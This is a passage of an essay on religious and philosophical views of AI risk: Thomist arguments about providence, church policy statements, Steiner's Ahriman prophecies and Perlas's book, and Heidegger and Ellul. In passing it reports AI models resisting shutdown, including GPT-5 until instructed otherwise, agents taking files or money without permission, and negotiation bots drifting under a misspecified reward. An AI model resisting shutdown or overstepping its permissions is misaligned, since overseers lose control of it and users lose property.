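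One reason comes from natural law, the idea that we can learn what God wants of us from the inclinations he has given us. Aquinas counted having and raising children among these, and thought that humanity as a whole must do so, though not every person must. If we caused our own extinction, the entire species would permanently fail at its purpose. Another reason is humility. Aquinas held that pride, the wish to have powers that belong to God, is the gravest sin, and that decisions about life and death belong to God. A species killed by a technology it had wrongly believed it could control would have committed this sin on an enormous scale. Riedener's remaining reason is that human beings, alone among physical creatures, can know God and bear his image, so creation would lose its most valuable part without them.

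Riedener then considers the inference that an all-knowing, all-powerful and loving God will not let us die out, or that if he does it must be for the best, so either way we need do nothing. Riedener replies with the example of road accidents. A Christian may believe that every accident accords with God's will, and may take comfort in this, but she must still stop at red lights and check her brakes as carefully as anyone else. Aquinas insisted on such care. Her comfort comes from trust in God, which is different from optimism that the accident will not happen.

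A defender of the strong form will say that extinction is a special case, since God has promised to prevent it but has not promised to prevent traffic accidents. Riedener doubts that the promise in Genesis 9 should give us much confidence, because if all the misery we know of is compatible with providence, extinction might be too. He adds that the Bible has more passages about a grim end than about a boundless future, and cites Revelation 20, where the nations gather for war just before the earth and the heavens vanish. He concludes from this that extinction by human hands is "a very live option". That goes a little too far, since in the same chapter fire from heaven destroys the armies. But the chapter gives no support to the view that humanity will have a long and secure future.

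Even a clear promise might not remove the duty to take precautions, because God might keep the promise through them. In Acts 27, during a storm at sea, an angel tells Paul that nobody on board will die. When the sailors try to slip away in the ship's boat, Paul warns the soldiers that they cannot be saved unless the sailors stay. The soldiers cut the boat loose, and everyone reaches land. Paul evidently believed both that God had settled the outcome and that it depended on what the soldiers did. In Matthew 4, the devil quotes a psalm about God's protection and invites Jesus to throw himself off the temple. Jesus refuses, because people should not put God to the test. A Christian developer who released a dangerous system, relying on God's promise in Genesis 9, would be doing something similar. *Called to Share the Father's Love for Humanity's Future*, written for a Catholic publication, also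 presents safeguarding the future as cooperation with God.

Riedener also discusses the philosopher Dominic Roser, who gives providence more practical weight and has suggested that Christianity warrants giving up some control. Riedener finds this position unstable because he thinks God's existence must either leave the need for caution unchanged or remove it entirely. He sees no reason why a Christian should check the brakes half as often as an atheist.

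This seems too neat, because people can be partly confident of a promise. Suppose a Christian is 90 per cent sure that God will prevent extinction, and would otherwise put the risk at 5 per cent, the lower end of a range that Riedener quotes for climate change, nuclear war and AI together. Her faith lowers her estimate tenfold, to 0.5 per cent, or one in 200. But no regulator would license an airliner with a one in 200 chance of crashing, so she still has ample reason to want precautions. Only complete certainty would remove that reason, and the texts do not justify such certainty.

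Riedener answers two more arguments that bear on AI developers. The first relies on the doctrine of double effect, introduced by Aquinas, which says that it can be permissible to cause a harm you foresee but do not intend. On this argument, developers who intend only cures and prosperity do no wrong if disaster follows. Riedener replies that good intentions do not excuse a driver who speeds through a crossing to be on time for a faculty meeting. The harm must be in proportion to the good and necessary to achieve it, and he thinks safety research and political agreements would reduce the risk while preserving most of the benefits. The second argument is that Christians owe more to the neighbour in front of them than to distant generations. Riedener agrees that this may be true of charity, but he classes avoiding extinction with the duty not to kill, which does not weaken with distance in time.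 A church therefore could not make up for neglecting the risk by giving more to the poor.

That conclusion is easiest to accept when applied to the people who build the technology. A nurse who has nothing to do with AI is not killing anyone by giving her spare money to a food bank. Riedener deliberately asks what humanity as a whole owes, and leaves open what any one person must do. He also considers only extinction that happens before a non-human intelligence has replaced us, and does not settle whether the universe would lose its most valuable part if an AI took our place. A Christian who accepts the soul objection would clearly say yes, because on that view no machine, however intelligent, could bear the image of God.

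### Why no AI system could prove the claim wrong

The argument from providence is no basis for predicting what AI systems will do. Being certain that humanity will survive until the end God has set gives a Christian no reason to expect the next model to accept shutdown or stay out of other people's computers, or to doubt that terrorists could use it to make a pathogen that kills a billion people. Humanity could survive a model that resists shutdown or breaks into computers, and it could survive such a pandemic. Two engineers who disagree about God should therefore make the same predictions about a shutdown test.

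Some Christians say this openly. *Image and Artifact*, an unsigned 2026 statement made up of affirmations and denials, affirms that God governs "the rise and use of every technology" and says that the future belongs to God "and not to the algorithm". Its introduction says the statement makes no prophecy about "what engineering will or will not accomplish". That limit is sensible, but it means that an appeal to providence cannot replace a safety assessment.

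The strong form rules out one event, the extinction of humanity before the end that God has set. It therefore has a little empirical content in Popper's terms, but nobody would be left to record that event. Nobody could confirm the technical account's final step, a prediction of extinction, either, but testers can already check its earlier steps.

Even human extinction would not contradict Faithroot's version of the argument. If AI killed everyone, the writer would say that the end had come in God's time, and that humanity had not really perished because believers look forward to resurrection. Both additions are orthodox Christian beliefs, so it would be unfair to accuse the writer of inventing them to dodge an objection. Together, though, they have the effect that Flew described in his parable of the gardener. They make "AI will not wipe out human life" compatible with AI killing every human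 being now alive. Someone who hears the sentence as reassurance about the next fifty years has misunderstood it, though understandably.

### How many people believe it

Pollsters appear not to have asked the public whether God would prevent AI from destroying humanity, but they have asked evangelicals how they feel about AI. Infinity Concepts and Grey Matter Research surveyed 1,039 evangelicals. According to Outreach Magazine's *Evangelicals View AI with Cautious Optimism, New Study Reveals*, 25 per cent viewed AI positively, 38 per cent negatively and 28 per cent neutrally. The vast majority thought AI was simply a tool that people can use for good or evil. Seven in ten said AI made them concerned about the future, and about as many believed it was dangerous.

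A 2026 survey of Protestant churchgoers by Lifeway, a Southern Baptist organisation, asked a narrower question, whether they were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity. Baptist Press reports that 28 per cent disagreed and 11 per cent were unsure, which leaves about six in ten concerned.

Neither result shows how many people hold the strong form, since a person can worry about jobs, deepfakes or her children's faith while being certain that humanity will survive. But the figures suggest that the 2019 instruction not to fear the future has not made evangelicals relaxed about AI. To find out how belief in providence affects support for restricting AI, a pollster would have to ask the same people whether they agree that God will not allow AI to cause human extinction and whether they want governments to restrict AI.

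Some Christians give secular reasons for doubting that AI will kill everyone. In September 2026 Evangelicals Now interviewed several British scientists and ministers for *AI takeover*, after a researcher at Anthropic had put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than ten per cent. Gavin Merrifield of the organisation Christians in Science suspected that AI companies were calling for caution because their investments looked shaky. John Wyatt, a research scientist, thought extinction "overblown" but expected that AI agents could do catastrophic damage to computer systems. The biophysicist David Watts argued that robots need electricity and people do not, and that rival factions of superintelligent robots would probably fight each other. Only Mike Jackson, a Baptist minister, appealed to God's plans for humanity, which he saw as a source of hope, though he did not claim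 that extinction was impossible.

Most of these reasons can be judged on ordinary evidence, and some are not strong. Humanity lived without electricity for millennia, but there were only about a billion people in 1800, and more than eight billion now depend on powered pumps, refrigeration and hospitals. A war between superintelligent machines would endanger people too. Still, a handful of well-informed believers gave mostly secular reasons for their doubts, which is some evidence that belief in providence is not the main reason Christians reject predictions of extinction.

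### What the same churches ask of governments

In June 2023 the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, adopted the resolution *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*. It ends by affirming that God will bring the world to its appropriate end "in His own time and in His own way", and that no technology will ever be able to usurp his power. The same resolution warns that AI may have dangerous and dehumanising outcomes, states that Christians must shape it before it has affected their communities, and calls on government and industry leaders to develop, regulate and use it "with the utmost care and discernment". Alford (2023), in *SBC becomes first major denomination to pass resolution on artificial intelligence*, explains that the text was meant to guide the denomination's lobbyists as well as church leaders.

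The resolution does not mention extinction or name any law that Southern Baptists want. They have not gone much further since. Baptist Message's *Messengers adopt 2026 SBC resolutions* (2026) lists the eleven resolutions that delegates passed in Orlando in June 2026, and none is about AI as such. The closest says that digital tools cannot replace the physical gathering of a church. Shortly before that meeting, some Southern Baptist leaders backed the Brentwood Statement, on the use of AI in Christian ministry. The denomination pays attention to AI, but mostly to what it might do to churches.

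In 2025 the National Association of Evangelicals, which represents many American evangelical denominations and churches, joined other faith leaders in opposing a proposal in Congress that would have stopped states from regulating AI. On its AI policy page, it asks Congress to leave state laws in place, protect minors and set limits on chatbots. It argues there from Genesis 1, where God makes human beings in his image, that laws are needed to uphold their dignity. In October 2026 it issued a policy statement on AI, according to a Wall Street Journal column in the Indian newspaper Mint. Its president, Walter Kim, told the columnist that AI raises "the larger question of what does it mean to be human". These Christians see no conflict between supporting regulation because people are made in God's image and believing that God's providence is a reason not to panic.

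Kim has also gone further than the association's requests to Congress. In October 2025 he signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. The statement's page listed 71,390 signatures by late 2026. Other religious signatories included the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore and Paolo Benanti, a papal adviser on AI. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes Kim's and Moore's reasons for signing. Kim did not want people to "rush to build machines and mechanisms we cannot control". Moore called creating superintelligent machines unnecessary, as well as "unacceptably dangerous and immoral". Neither quotation mentions providence, and an atheist who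 accepted the technical account could agree with both. Kim made the point about passivity most directly in a July 2026 newspaper article, *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI* (Kim 2026). He wrote that "we must shape AI before it shapes us" and warned that a worldview which puts human flourishing first "won't emerge spontaneously".

Moore had appealed to providence in an earlier letter to President Donald Trump, which he wrote with another pastor, Samuel Rodriguez. Perrigo reported on it in May 2025 in *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*, and the full text is on the Future of Life Institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025) page. The pastors tell Trump that he leads the world "by Divine Providence to also guide AI". They ask him for an advisory council and oppose "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control", but they also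 insist that America must win the AI race and should not slow down. In this account God's control of history works through a politician, who can fail, so the pastors had reason to lobby him. The letter does not address whether a country can race at full speed and still stop short of superintelligence.

### Whether trust in providence has led to inaction

So far, believing that God will not let humanity be destroyed has not kept church leaders from acting on AI. The institutions that most firmly declare God's control over history have also asked for regulation, and in April 2026 other religious leaders pressed Congress to limit AI weapons, according to Axios' *Faith leaders urge Congress to limit AI weapons* (2026). This is good evidence that the belief does not have to produce passivity, but poor evidence about ordinary believers, because people who think nothing needs doing rarely issue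 statements. The churches' own requests have mostly concerned children, chatbots and human dignity. The call for a ban on superintelligence came from a wider coalition that some church leaders joined, in a statement launched by the Future of Life Institute, which exists to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

Belief in providence may have a subtler effect on priorities. People who are sure that humanity will survive might work hard against present harms and give little thought to the risk of extinction. The record of the Southern Baptists would fit that description, but so would the records of many secular organisations, which also care more about what AI is doing now. Without a survey that measures the belief itself, nobody can tell how much it affects these priorities.

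The Wall Street Journal column describes Joseph Hutchinson, a 74-year-old pastor in Orangeburg, South Carolina, who told his Baptist congregation that "AI wants to be God" and that its powers of surveillance would serve the apocalypse in the Book of Revelation. The investor Peter Thiel and the writer Paul Kingsnorth have also applied this kind of prophecy to AI. Hutchinson is not afraid for himself, because he expects God to take believers up to heaven in the rapture, but he worries about people who are not ready. He also opposes slowing AI down, saying that China might get ahead.

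## Rudolf Steiner's followers and the spirit called Ahriman

While Hutchinson drew his warning about AI from the Book of Revelation, Rudolf Steiner's followers draw theirs from lectures he gave about a century ago, and they call the danger Ahriman. They think people have to act, because they do not expect God to take them out of its reach.

Steiner, who died in 1925, taught that people can train themselves to perceive a spiritual world, and he called his teachings anthroposophy, or spiritual science. Most outsiders know anthroposophy through Waldorf schools. The first opened in Stuttgart in September 1919 because a cigarette manufacturer, Emil Molt, wanted a school for his employees' children, according to German History in Documents and Images. The movement is headquartered at the Goetheanum in Switzerland. *Rudolf Steiner at 100* (2026), from Harvard's Center for the Study of World Religions,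 calls anthroposophy "a spiritual movement with the soul of a university" and reports that Waldorf education is now growing fastest far from where it began.

### The coming of Ahriman

Ahriman was originally the evil spirit of Zoroastrianism, the religion of ancient Persia. Steiner used the name for one of two powers that he believed pull people off balance. He taught that Lucifer stirs up fanaticism and false mysticism, that Ahriman makes people "dry, prosaic, philistine" and convinces them that only matter exists, and that Christ helps them keep their balance between the two. In *The Ahrimanic Deception*, a lecture given in Zurich, Steiner (1919) said that Lucifer had lived on earth as a human being in Asia in the third millennium BC, as Christ later did in Jesus. He predicted that Ahriman would appear in human form in the West in the third millennium AD. In a lecture five days later, he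 said that nobody could prevent this and that what mattered was whether people would recognise Ahriman (Rudolf Steiner e.Lib, 1919).

Steiner listed signs that Ahriman was preparing for his arrival. They included the belief that mathematics fully explains the universe, the power of bankers, nationalism, party quarrels in which each side can prove its case equally well, and Christians' insistence on reading the Gospels literally. He wanted his followers to learn science thoroughly but to remember that it shows only one side of reality, as a photograph shows one side of a tree.

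Steiner's prediction that Ahriman would appear in person is very hard to disprove. He allowed most of a thousand years for it and gave no way to identify Ahriman. He counted both materialism and pious Bible reading among the signs, so almost any modern society would show them. He also said that Ahriman would gain followers partly through people's refusal to accept such truths, so doubting the prophecy seems to confirm it.

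### The web of automata

Anthroposophists now connect AI with a lecture Steiner gave on 13 May 1921, *A Picture of Earth-Evolution in the Future* (Steiner, 1921). He said that human thinking had become "shadowy" since the fifteenth century. People could understand minerals but not life, and they treated their lifeless thoughts as harmless. He also said that the moon had once been part of the earth and would rejoin it in the eighth millennium. The lifeless thoughts would then turn into real beings, automata somewhere between mineral and plant, and spread over the earth "like a network of ghastly, spider-like creatures". These beings would have immense intelligence and evil intentions, and people who had never brought their thinking to life would have to live among them. Steiner offered spiritual science as protection, and said that beings from beyond the earth had been trying to bring it to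 humanity since the late 1870s.

In both Steiner's account and the technical account of AI risk, people produce something through their own thinking, do not take it seriously, and find that it acts by itself and is cleverer than they are. But Steiner's automata come alive through a cosmic event, while modern AI systems acquire unwanted goals through training.

The lecture's most testable claim is that the moon will reunite with the earth by the year 8000. Astronomers who bounce lasers off reflectors on the moon find that it is moving away from the earth by nearly four centimetres a year. To arrive by 8000, it would have to approach by more than 60 kilometres a year on average. Steiner dismissed astronomers' estimates of the moon's return as an illusion, and a follower could say that the reunion will be sudden, but the current evidence is against Steiner.

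### Nicanor Perlas and the last stand

The Filipino campaigner Nicanor Perlas did more than anyone to connect these lectures with the modern debate on AI. His publisher credits networks he led with stopping twelve nuclear power plants and getting 32 pesticide formulations banned, and he won the Right Livelihood Award, often called the alternative Nobel Prize. Perlas (2018) wrote in *Humanity's Last Stand* that AI may overwhelm and destroy the human species "in as little as 12 to 20 years from now". He used the term existential risk in the same sense as the philosophers who study it. He also expected great benefits from AI if people deployed it properly.

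After Perlas died in August 2025, Karl-Reinhard Kummer wrote a tribute to him in Das Goetheanum (2025), the movement's weekly. Kummer describes the alignment of AI with human values as "completely unresolved". He writes that algorithms combine with other algorithms until even their programmers cannot follow the result, and that a superintelligence might one day make decisions about life on earth in place of people. A researcher at an AI laboratory could agree with most of this.

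Perlas attributed the danger to Ahriman and a worse power called Sorath, which Steiner regarded as a stranger from outside the natural order. According to Roszell's admiring review, *Still Betting on the Humans*, Sorath aims to exterminate humankind. Ahriman and Sorath are both subordinate to Christ, who in Perlas's words "has the power to overcome all technological hindrances and dangers to humanity". Roszell concludes that humanity will succeed, but leaves open how many people will come through together and how long it will take.

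That seems at odds with the warning of extinction in *Humanity's Last Stand*. Perlas seems to have meant that Christ's help is available but people must take it up. Kummer says that the book's hopeful ending depends on an active awakening, and Roszell reports that Perlas felt in his heart that the mercy of the gods would be decisive. His claim of protection is therefore conditional, and it gives believers a stronger reason to act than the belief that God will never allow extinction.

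### Four temptations and a campaign

Perlas thought that evil works by substitution. It offers a material copy of something spiritual, and the closer the copy, the better the deception. Roszell lists four temptations of this kind:

- health, through tiny machines that repair the body;
- intelligence, as a counterfeit of spiritual development, at the cost of feeling and social understanding;
- strength, through robotics, in place of moral resilience;
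- immortality of the body, as a counterfeit of the transfigured body that Christians hope for.

Someone who does not believe in a transfigured body has no reason to see a longer life as a copy of one, and may simply want to live longer. Perlas also accepted that AI could improve medical diagnosis, so he needed a way to distinguish good medicine from medicine that leads people into temptation. His warning about intelligence is stronger because part of it does not depend on his theology. Researchers could test whether people who hand their thinking over to machines become worse at understanding others.

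Perlas's remedy begins with the individual, who must develop self-mastery and seek the help of spiritual beings. It then extends to what he called "collective human intelligence", meaning people thinking and acting together for the common good. He wanted anthroposophists to do more than study, by mobilising their farms, schools and youth groups, forming alliances with other spiritual movements, and working with campaigners who did not share their beliefs. He traced this global civil society back to the campaign against slavery and thought it had matured at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro.

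Roszell wrongly says its greatest success was "the fairly complete dismantling" of the World Trade Organization. The organisation still has more than 160 members, and its worst setback, the loss of a working appeals body in 2019, happened because the United States government blocked the appointment of judges. Perlas's own campaigns in the Philippines are better evidence that organised citizens can stop a technology.

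### Which of his claims could fail

Twelve to 20 years from 2018 means 2030 to 2038. Unlike most prophecies, the forecast has a date, but "may" and "as little as" make it hard to prove wrong. If humanity is flourishing in 2039, a defender can say that Perlas described only the earliest possibility. The forecast would have been easier to test if he had said how likely disaster was by 2038. Many secular forecasts of AI catastrophe have the same weakness.

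His economic warnings, as Kummer reports them, are ordinary predictions that AI will replace many call-centre workers, that countries such as the Philippines will lose national income, and that mass unemployment threatens much of Asia and Europe. They could be tested if they included dates and figures. Another claim can already be checked. According to a review of the book in Meer, the primary drive of an AI that talks to other AIs would be its own survival. Shutdown tests suggest that this is too strong, because GPT-5 stopped resisting once its instructions told it to comply, and a fixed drive to survive would not disappear when the instructions changed.

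No observation counts for or against the claim that Ahriman stands behind AI. Steiner said in a 1915 lecture that with every machine "we give a foothold to demonic elemental spirits". If that includes steam engines, it cannot explain why AI is more dangerous than a steam engine or help anyone choose the safer of two AI models. The claim may matter a great deal to someone's inner life as a reason to be alert around machines, but they could be alert without believing it.

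### How the Web became a fulfilled prophecy

Many anthroposophists think that Steiner foresaw the World Wide Web, and they cite this as a reason to trust him on AI. In the 2006 essay *The Being Of The Internet*, Prokofieff, a member of the movement's executive council, expressed dismay at how quickly the prophecy of 1921 "has become a reality on earth". He knew that Steiner had dated the spiders to the return of the moon, and he expected the internet to come alive then. Roszell says that Steiner predicted something like a dark web around the world by the end of the twentieth century, but the 1921 lecture gives no such date. He also says that the German magazine *Der Spiegel* devoted a page to the prediction in January 1998, as a description of the Web. If it did, that would show only that a journalist had also noticed the likeness.

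It helps to compare what Steiner said in that lecture with what people later built.

| | Steiner's web of 1921 | The World Wide Web |
|---|---|---|
| When | The eighth millennium, when the moon rejoins the earth | The early 1990s |
| What it is made of | Living creatures, half mineral and half plant | Computers, cables and files |
| Whose purposes it serves | Its own, which are evil | Those of the people and companies that use it |
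| Where it comes from | Lifeless human thoughts | Text, pictures and programs that people put there |
| Shape | A network that covers the earth | A network that covers the earth |

Steiner's image matches the Web in shape and loosely in origin, but its date is off by about 5,000 years. Much of the resemblance also depends on the name "Web", and Tim Berners-Lee, who invented it, had considered calling it the "Mine of Information". People in 1921 could also imagine the world inside a net without clairvoyance. Schwartz (2009), in *The Web as Will and Idea*, points out that telegraph cables already linked Europe with North America and India, and that the telegraph had fascinated Steiner as a boy because his father operated one at a railway station. A Swedish children's book of about 1915 had pictured the telephone network as a web spun by a spider.

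Schwartz is himself an anthroposophist, and his article is the best correction of the prophecy. He insists that Steiner meant physical webs five to six thousand years in the future. He also rejects Prokofieff's claim that "www" is a secret code for 666, the number of the beast in the Book of Revelation, because the Hebrew letter waw stands for six. Hebrew numerals are added together, so three waws make 18, which is also the value of the Hebrew word for life. Prokofieff had found more signs in a German hotel chain called Sorat and a make of satellite dish labelled SatAn. Schwartz asks why secret brotherhoods that want to hide Ahriman's approach would advertise it on hotels.

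Anyone with enough material and the freedom to choose which details count can find matches like these. Prokofieff puts Steiner's collected works at nearly 350 volumes, and a reader who knows what happened in the 1990s can search them for a sentence that fits and ignore the rest. Roszell also cites a 1916 prediction that something like an edict against thinking would go out from America before the year 2000. He takes this to refer to the technology behind fake news, but nobody issued an edict, and much of the technology came after 2000. An American law on school textbooks passed in 1995 would have fit the prediction at least as well.

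A fair test would also count Steiner's failed predictions. He expected anthroposophical work to grow until, by the end of the twentieth century, it began to reverse cultural decline. His followers call this the Culmination. Perlas judged that it had failed and devoted part of his book to learning from the failure. Roszell says it has only been delayed, citing the pianist and author Steffen Hartmann, who puts the delay at 2012 to 2033. Popper warned about this kind of reinterpretation, and Perlas deserves credit for accepting the simpler explanation that the Culmination failed.

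### The Facebook chatbots

Both reviewers repeat a story that spread widely in the summer of 2017. Roszell writes that Facebook shut down two programs when they began to improve their communication in ways humans could not follow, and that what looked like garbage was "new and viable programming". Meer treats the episode as a first case of AIs talking in a language we can no longer understand.

The real experiment was much less alarming. Mike Lewis and colleagues, most of them at Facebook, described it that June in the paper *Deal or No Deal?* They trained programs to bargain over a few books, hats and balls, first by imitating human negotiations and then by practising against each other. The programs were rewarded for the deal they got, not for proper English, so when both kept learning, their messages drifted into repetitive strings of ordinary words. The researchers wanted programs that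 could bargain with people, so they let only one of the two learn while the other stayed fixed. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, complained publicly that changing the settings of an experiment is not the same as pulling the plug on an AI.

The programs had not written any new code, and nothing in the experiment concerned their survival. The episode is a small example of the problem that technical accounts describe, because the researchers had rewarded something slightly different from what they wanted. This explains what happened without any need for Ahriman, and the researchers saw the result at once and corrected it.

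### What the remedy would change in a laboratory

An engineer who accepted everything in Perlas's book would still have to decide what to reward in training, how to test for unwanted goals and when to stop a release. None of the book's 21 chapter titles refers to these decisions, though there are chapters on biodynamic agriculture and the youth movement. The publisher's summary calls for immediate steps to align technology with human values, but through a healthier society around AI. A better society might produce better laboratories, but it would not by itself show engineers whether a model had hidden goals.

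Perlas did make one proposal that would affect design. Roszell reports that he accepted people coming together with machines in the future, provided that the machines "function only as enhanced senses". Taken literally, this would allow a system that reads an X-ray and forbid one that books the operation. It would rule out nearly all of the agents that companies now sell, and so prevent most of the incidents in which models took files or money without permission. Developers would lose a great deal of useful work, and some would refuse to comply. But the rule is clear, and a regulator could enforce at least parts of it.

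Public pressure could also change how companies test. Perlas praised whistleblowers from Silicon Valley, who he believed were inspired by the archangel Michael. A law that protected whistleblowers, or required companies to report their test results, would expose hidden failures. Campaigners could win such a law without agreeing about Michael, as Perlas recognised when he urged anthroposophists to work with people outside the movement.

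### What anthroposophists wrote in 2025 and 2026

Perlas's successors disagree about AI. Das Goetheanum's *The Double-Edged Sword of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) comes closest to his view and adopts his plan for an alliance of spiritual movements. The article holds that machines can never be conscious, which is the soul objection in another form, but does not treat this as reassuring. It suggests that a powerful "anti-human higher being" may have found a body in the world's connected computers. In its view, anyone who thinks they are talking to this being through a chatbot has been tricked by it. Steiner had said that Ahriman would appear as a human being, so the article changes his prophecy to fit the internet.

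A gentler essay from the same month, "Learning from the Coldness of the Machine" in Das Goetheanum, quotes Steiner's remark about demons in machines and his insistence that he was not criticising the age. He thought that the harmful forces lose their power when people pay attention to them. The essay compares language models to large spiders that gather scattered data and weave it into text. Prokofieff used the spider as an image of enslavement, but this comparison refers to the spiders in a story by the German poet Novalis, which help to bring heavenly harmony to earth. The essay also warns that models sometimes state falsehoods with complete confidence, and advises users to check where a text comes from.

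Writing from 2026 has been more concerned with society. In April, Jan Göschel argued that AI amplifies control and war, and that morality and wisdom can humanise the "digital monsters", according to Goetheanum's *To set the heart against the beasts we have created ourselves* (2026). In Frankfurt in January, Martin discussed how to prepare children for a future with these machines (*Screens, artificial intelligence and robotics*, 2026).

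The most practical answer came from Pauletto (2025), the Goetheanum's head of IT. *Intelligence Is not Intelligenz* reports that in 25 years of work he has often seen people lose their fear of computers once they understood how the machines work. He has studied AI for the same reason, and he prefers open-source software because he can inspect it. This is good advice against superstition, but it works less well as a safeguard. Pauletto notes that the central code of a neural network often runs to only a few lines, but those lines reveal little about what a trained model will do, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers set in training. Das Goetheanum's *We Do Not Know* (2025) reports that the novelist Daniel Kehlmann made a similar point at a philosophy festival in Cologne, saying that even the developers do not know exactly why their systems work.

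## Heidegger and Ellul on technology as a danger to the spirit

In 1954 the German philosopher Martin Heidegger and the French sociologist Jacques Ellul each published an account of technology as a spiritual danger that involves no evil spirit. Heidegger wrote in an essay that there is "no demonry of technology", a view that Steiner's followers could not accept. He thought the danger lay in how people come to see the world. Ellul, a Protestant who also wrote theology, blamed the search for efficiency and thought the danger lay in the methods people use to run the world. Neither expected machines to rebel. On either view, an AI system could do exactly what its makers intended and still add to the harm.

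### From a silver chalice to a power station

In *The Question Concerning Technology*, Heidegger begins with the ordinary view that technology is a human activity and a means to an end. He calls this view correct, since it fits a jet aircraft as well as a sawmill, but he thinks it hides what matters most. If technology were only a tool, people would just have to learn to handle it properly.

He then asks what it is to make something, and takes the example of a silver chalice. Aristotle named four things that account for it: the silver, the shape, the rite that the chalice is for, and the silversmith. Heidegger argues that the Greeks saw all four as working together to let something appear that was not there before, whereas we tend to see the silversmith as the real cause and the rest as material and planning. He calls letting something appear in this way "revealing". Making a thing is therefore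 also a way of showing what things are.

For Heidegger, modern technology reveals things too, but by making demands on them. A windmill turns when the wind blows and stores nothing, whereas a mining company treats land as a coal deposit and stockpiles the coal until someone needs it. An old wooden bridge left the Rhine as it was, but a hydroelectric plant turns the river into a supplier of water power. Heidegger expects the reply that the Rhine is still a river in a landscape, and answers that the holiday industry has put the landscape on call as well, for tour groups to inspect.

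Heidegger calls things that stand ready for use *Bestand*, which means "stock" in ordinary German and which his translator rendered as "standing-reserve". An airliner on a runway is an object, but what matters is that it is available to carry passengers. He calls the way of revealing that turns everything into stock *Gestell*, or "Enframing". Enframing is not a machine, and nobody decided to adopt it.

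Heidegger thinks people then start to appear as stock too, and he cites talk of "human resources" and of a clinic's supply of patients. He also describes a forester who walks the same paths as his grandfather but now serves an industry that needs wood for paper, which goes to magazines that tell the public what to think. Heidegger says that people never become mere stock, because they also do the ordering, but he thinks they come to the brink of it while imagining themselves lords of the earth.

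Enframing also drives out other ways of seeing. Heidegger writes that even God can come to be seen as just one cause among others and lose all that is holy. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger on Technology* (2025) explains that his main concern was this loss, not nuclear weapons, lost jobs or ruined attention spans.

Heidegger also remarked that the will to master technology grows more urgent as technology threatens to slip out of control. Applied to AI, this could mean that alignment research is one more attempt at mastery and leaves the deeper problem untouched. That may be so, but anyone killed by a system that has escaped control loses every way of seeing a forest. Heidegger wrote that the threat does not come "in the first instance" from lethal machines, but he asserted this order of importance more than he argued for it.

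### The saving power and the god

Heidegger bases his hope on two lines by the German poet Friedrich Hölderlin: "But where danger is, grows / The saving power also." In "The Turning", another essay in the English volume *The Question Concerning Technology*, he gives their source as the hymn "Patmos". Patmos is the island where, by tradition, John received the visions in the Book of Revelation.

Heidegger took the lines to mean that the rescue starts with seeing the danger clearly. Enframing is one way of revealing, but it hides that there are others. Someone who recognises it as one way among several has already begun to recover what it hid, namely that people have a part in how things show themselves. People sometimes quote the lines more broadly, as if dangerous technologies produced their own remedies.

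Heidegger looked to art for help because the Greek word *technē* once covered both craft and the fine arts, but he added that no one can tell whether art will succeed. Ziarek explains in *The (Techno-)Poetical Rescue* that the turn from danger to rescue also requires people to learn to be mortals, which for Heidegger involves a relation to their own death that other animals lack.

In a 1966 interview with the magazine *Der Spiegel*, Heidegger said that philosophy could not directly change the state of the world, and that "only a god can save us", his most famous sentence on the subject. He gave the interview on condition that it appear only after his death, and it came out in 1976. The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben, in a text published by Autonomies (2025), denies that the sentence is a prophecy, because Heidegger immediately added that people could prepare themselves, through thinking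 and poetry, for a god to appear or to stay away.

The god Heidegger had in mind was probably a new sense of the holy that would give people some measure other than usefulness, though his meaning is not clear. He was not promising that the God of the Bible would step in. Nor did he expect the churches to solve the problem, since Agamben lists religion among the powers that Heidegger thought could no longer guide Western peoples. People could not manufacture this new sense of the holy, because a god designed to solve the problem of technology would be one more piece of equipment. Heidegger identified where protection would have to come from but gave no assurance that it would come.

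### Objections to Heidegger

Heidegger's theory of Enframing is hard to test. Between 2023 and 2024, engineers removed four dams from the Klamath River in Oregon and California, after a long campaign by the Yurok and other tribes to bring back the salmon. People there seem to have stopped seeing the river as a power supply. A follower of Heidegger could reply that the owner agreed partly because a new licence would have cost more than removal. The follower could also have taken a decision to keep the dams as confirmation of the theory. A survey of how people see rivers would not help, because Heidegger could call the survey itself an instance of Enframing.

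Another difficulty is that Roman landowners treated slaves as stock long before modern technology existed, which suggests that the attitude does not depend on it. Heidegger held that the essence of modern technology was at work before the machines that display it, and that seventeenth-century physics was its herald. This offers a reply, but it makes his claim even harder to test, and he did not apply the idea to Rome.

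Some critics object to Heidegger's politics as well as his theory. He joined the Nazi Party in 1933. Victor Farias, a Chilean who had studied with him, reopened the matter with a book in 1987, and virtually every French philosopher of note took a side, according to The New York Review of Books. Heidegger's politics do not refute his argument about the Rhine, but one of his remarks bears directly on it. In a 1949 lecture from which the essay grew, he said that mechanised farming was in essence the same as the manufacture of corpses in gas chambers. He left this comparison out of the 1954 essay. A theory that treats farm machinery and death camps as essentially the same misses the most important difference between them.

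Heidegger at least partly escapes the charge of fatalism. He insists that Enframing is not a fate that compels anyone, and he rejects both pushing on blindly with technology and cursing it as the devil's work. He proposes reflection instead, "here and now and in little things". This does not help an official who must decide whether to license an AI system. It works better as an attitude, like one of Hare's bliks, because a hospital manager who notices herself talking about the supply of patients may start to treat them differently.

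### Ellul and the one best way

Ellul's book attracted little attention in France. In 1961 the novelist Aldous Huxley recommended it to an American research centre, which led to the translation that made it famous, *The Technological Society* (Ellul, 1964). The book is about what Ellul called technique, of which machines are only one example. His definition, quoted by EBSCO, covers all the methods that have "absolute efficiency" in every field of human activity. The book discusses economic planning, propaganda, vocational guidance, sport and medicine. A farmer who sows as his father did is following custom, but he is using a technique if he spaces his seeds as an agronomist has prescribed after measuring yields.

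Ellul even counted magic as a technique, because its practitioners use fixed procedures to make the gods deliver a result. He thought magic never progressed, partly because it is harder to judge a spell than to see that one axe cuts better than another. When a spell failed, people blamed the magician and kept the spell, much as astrologers, in Popper's account, kept their astrology despite evidence against it.

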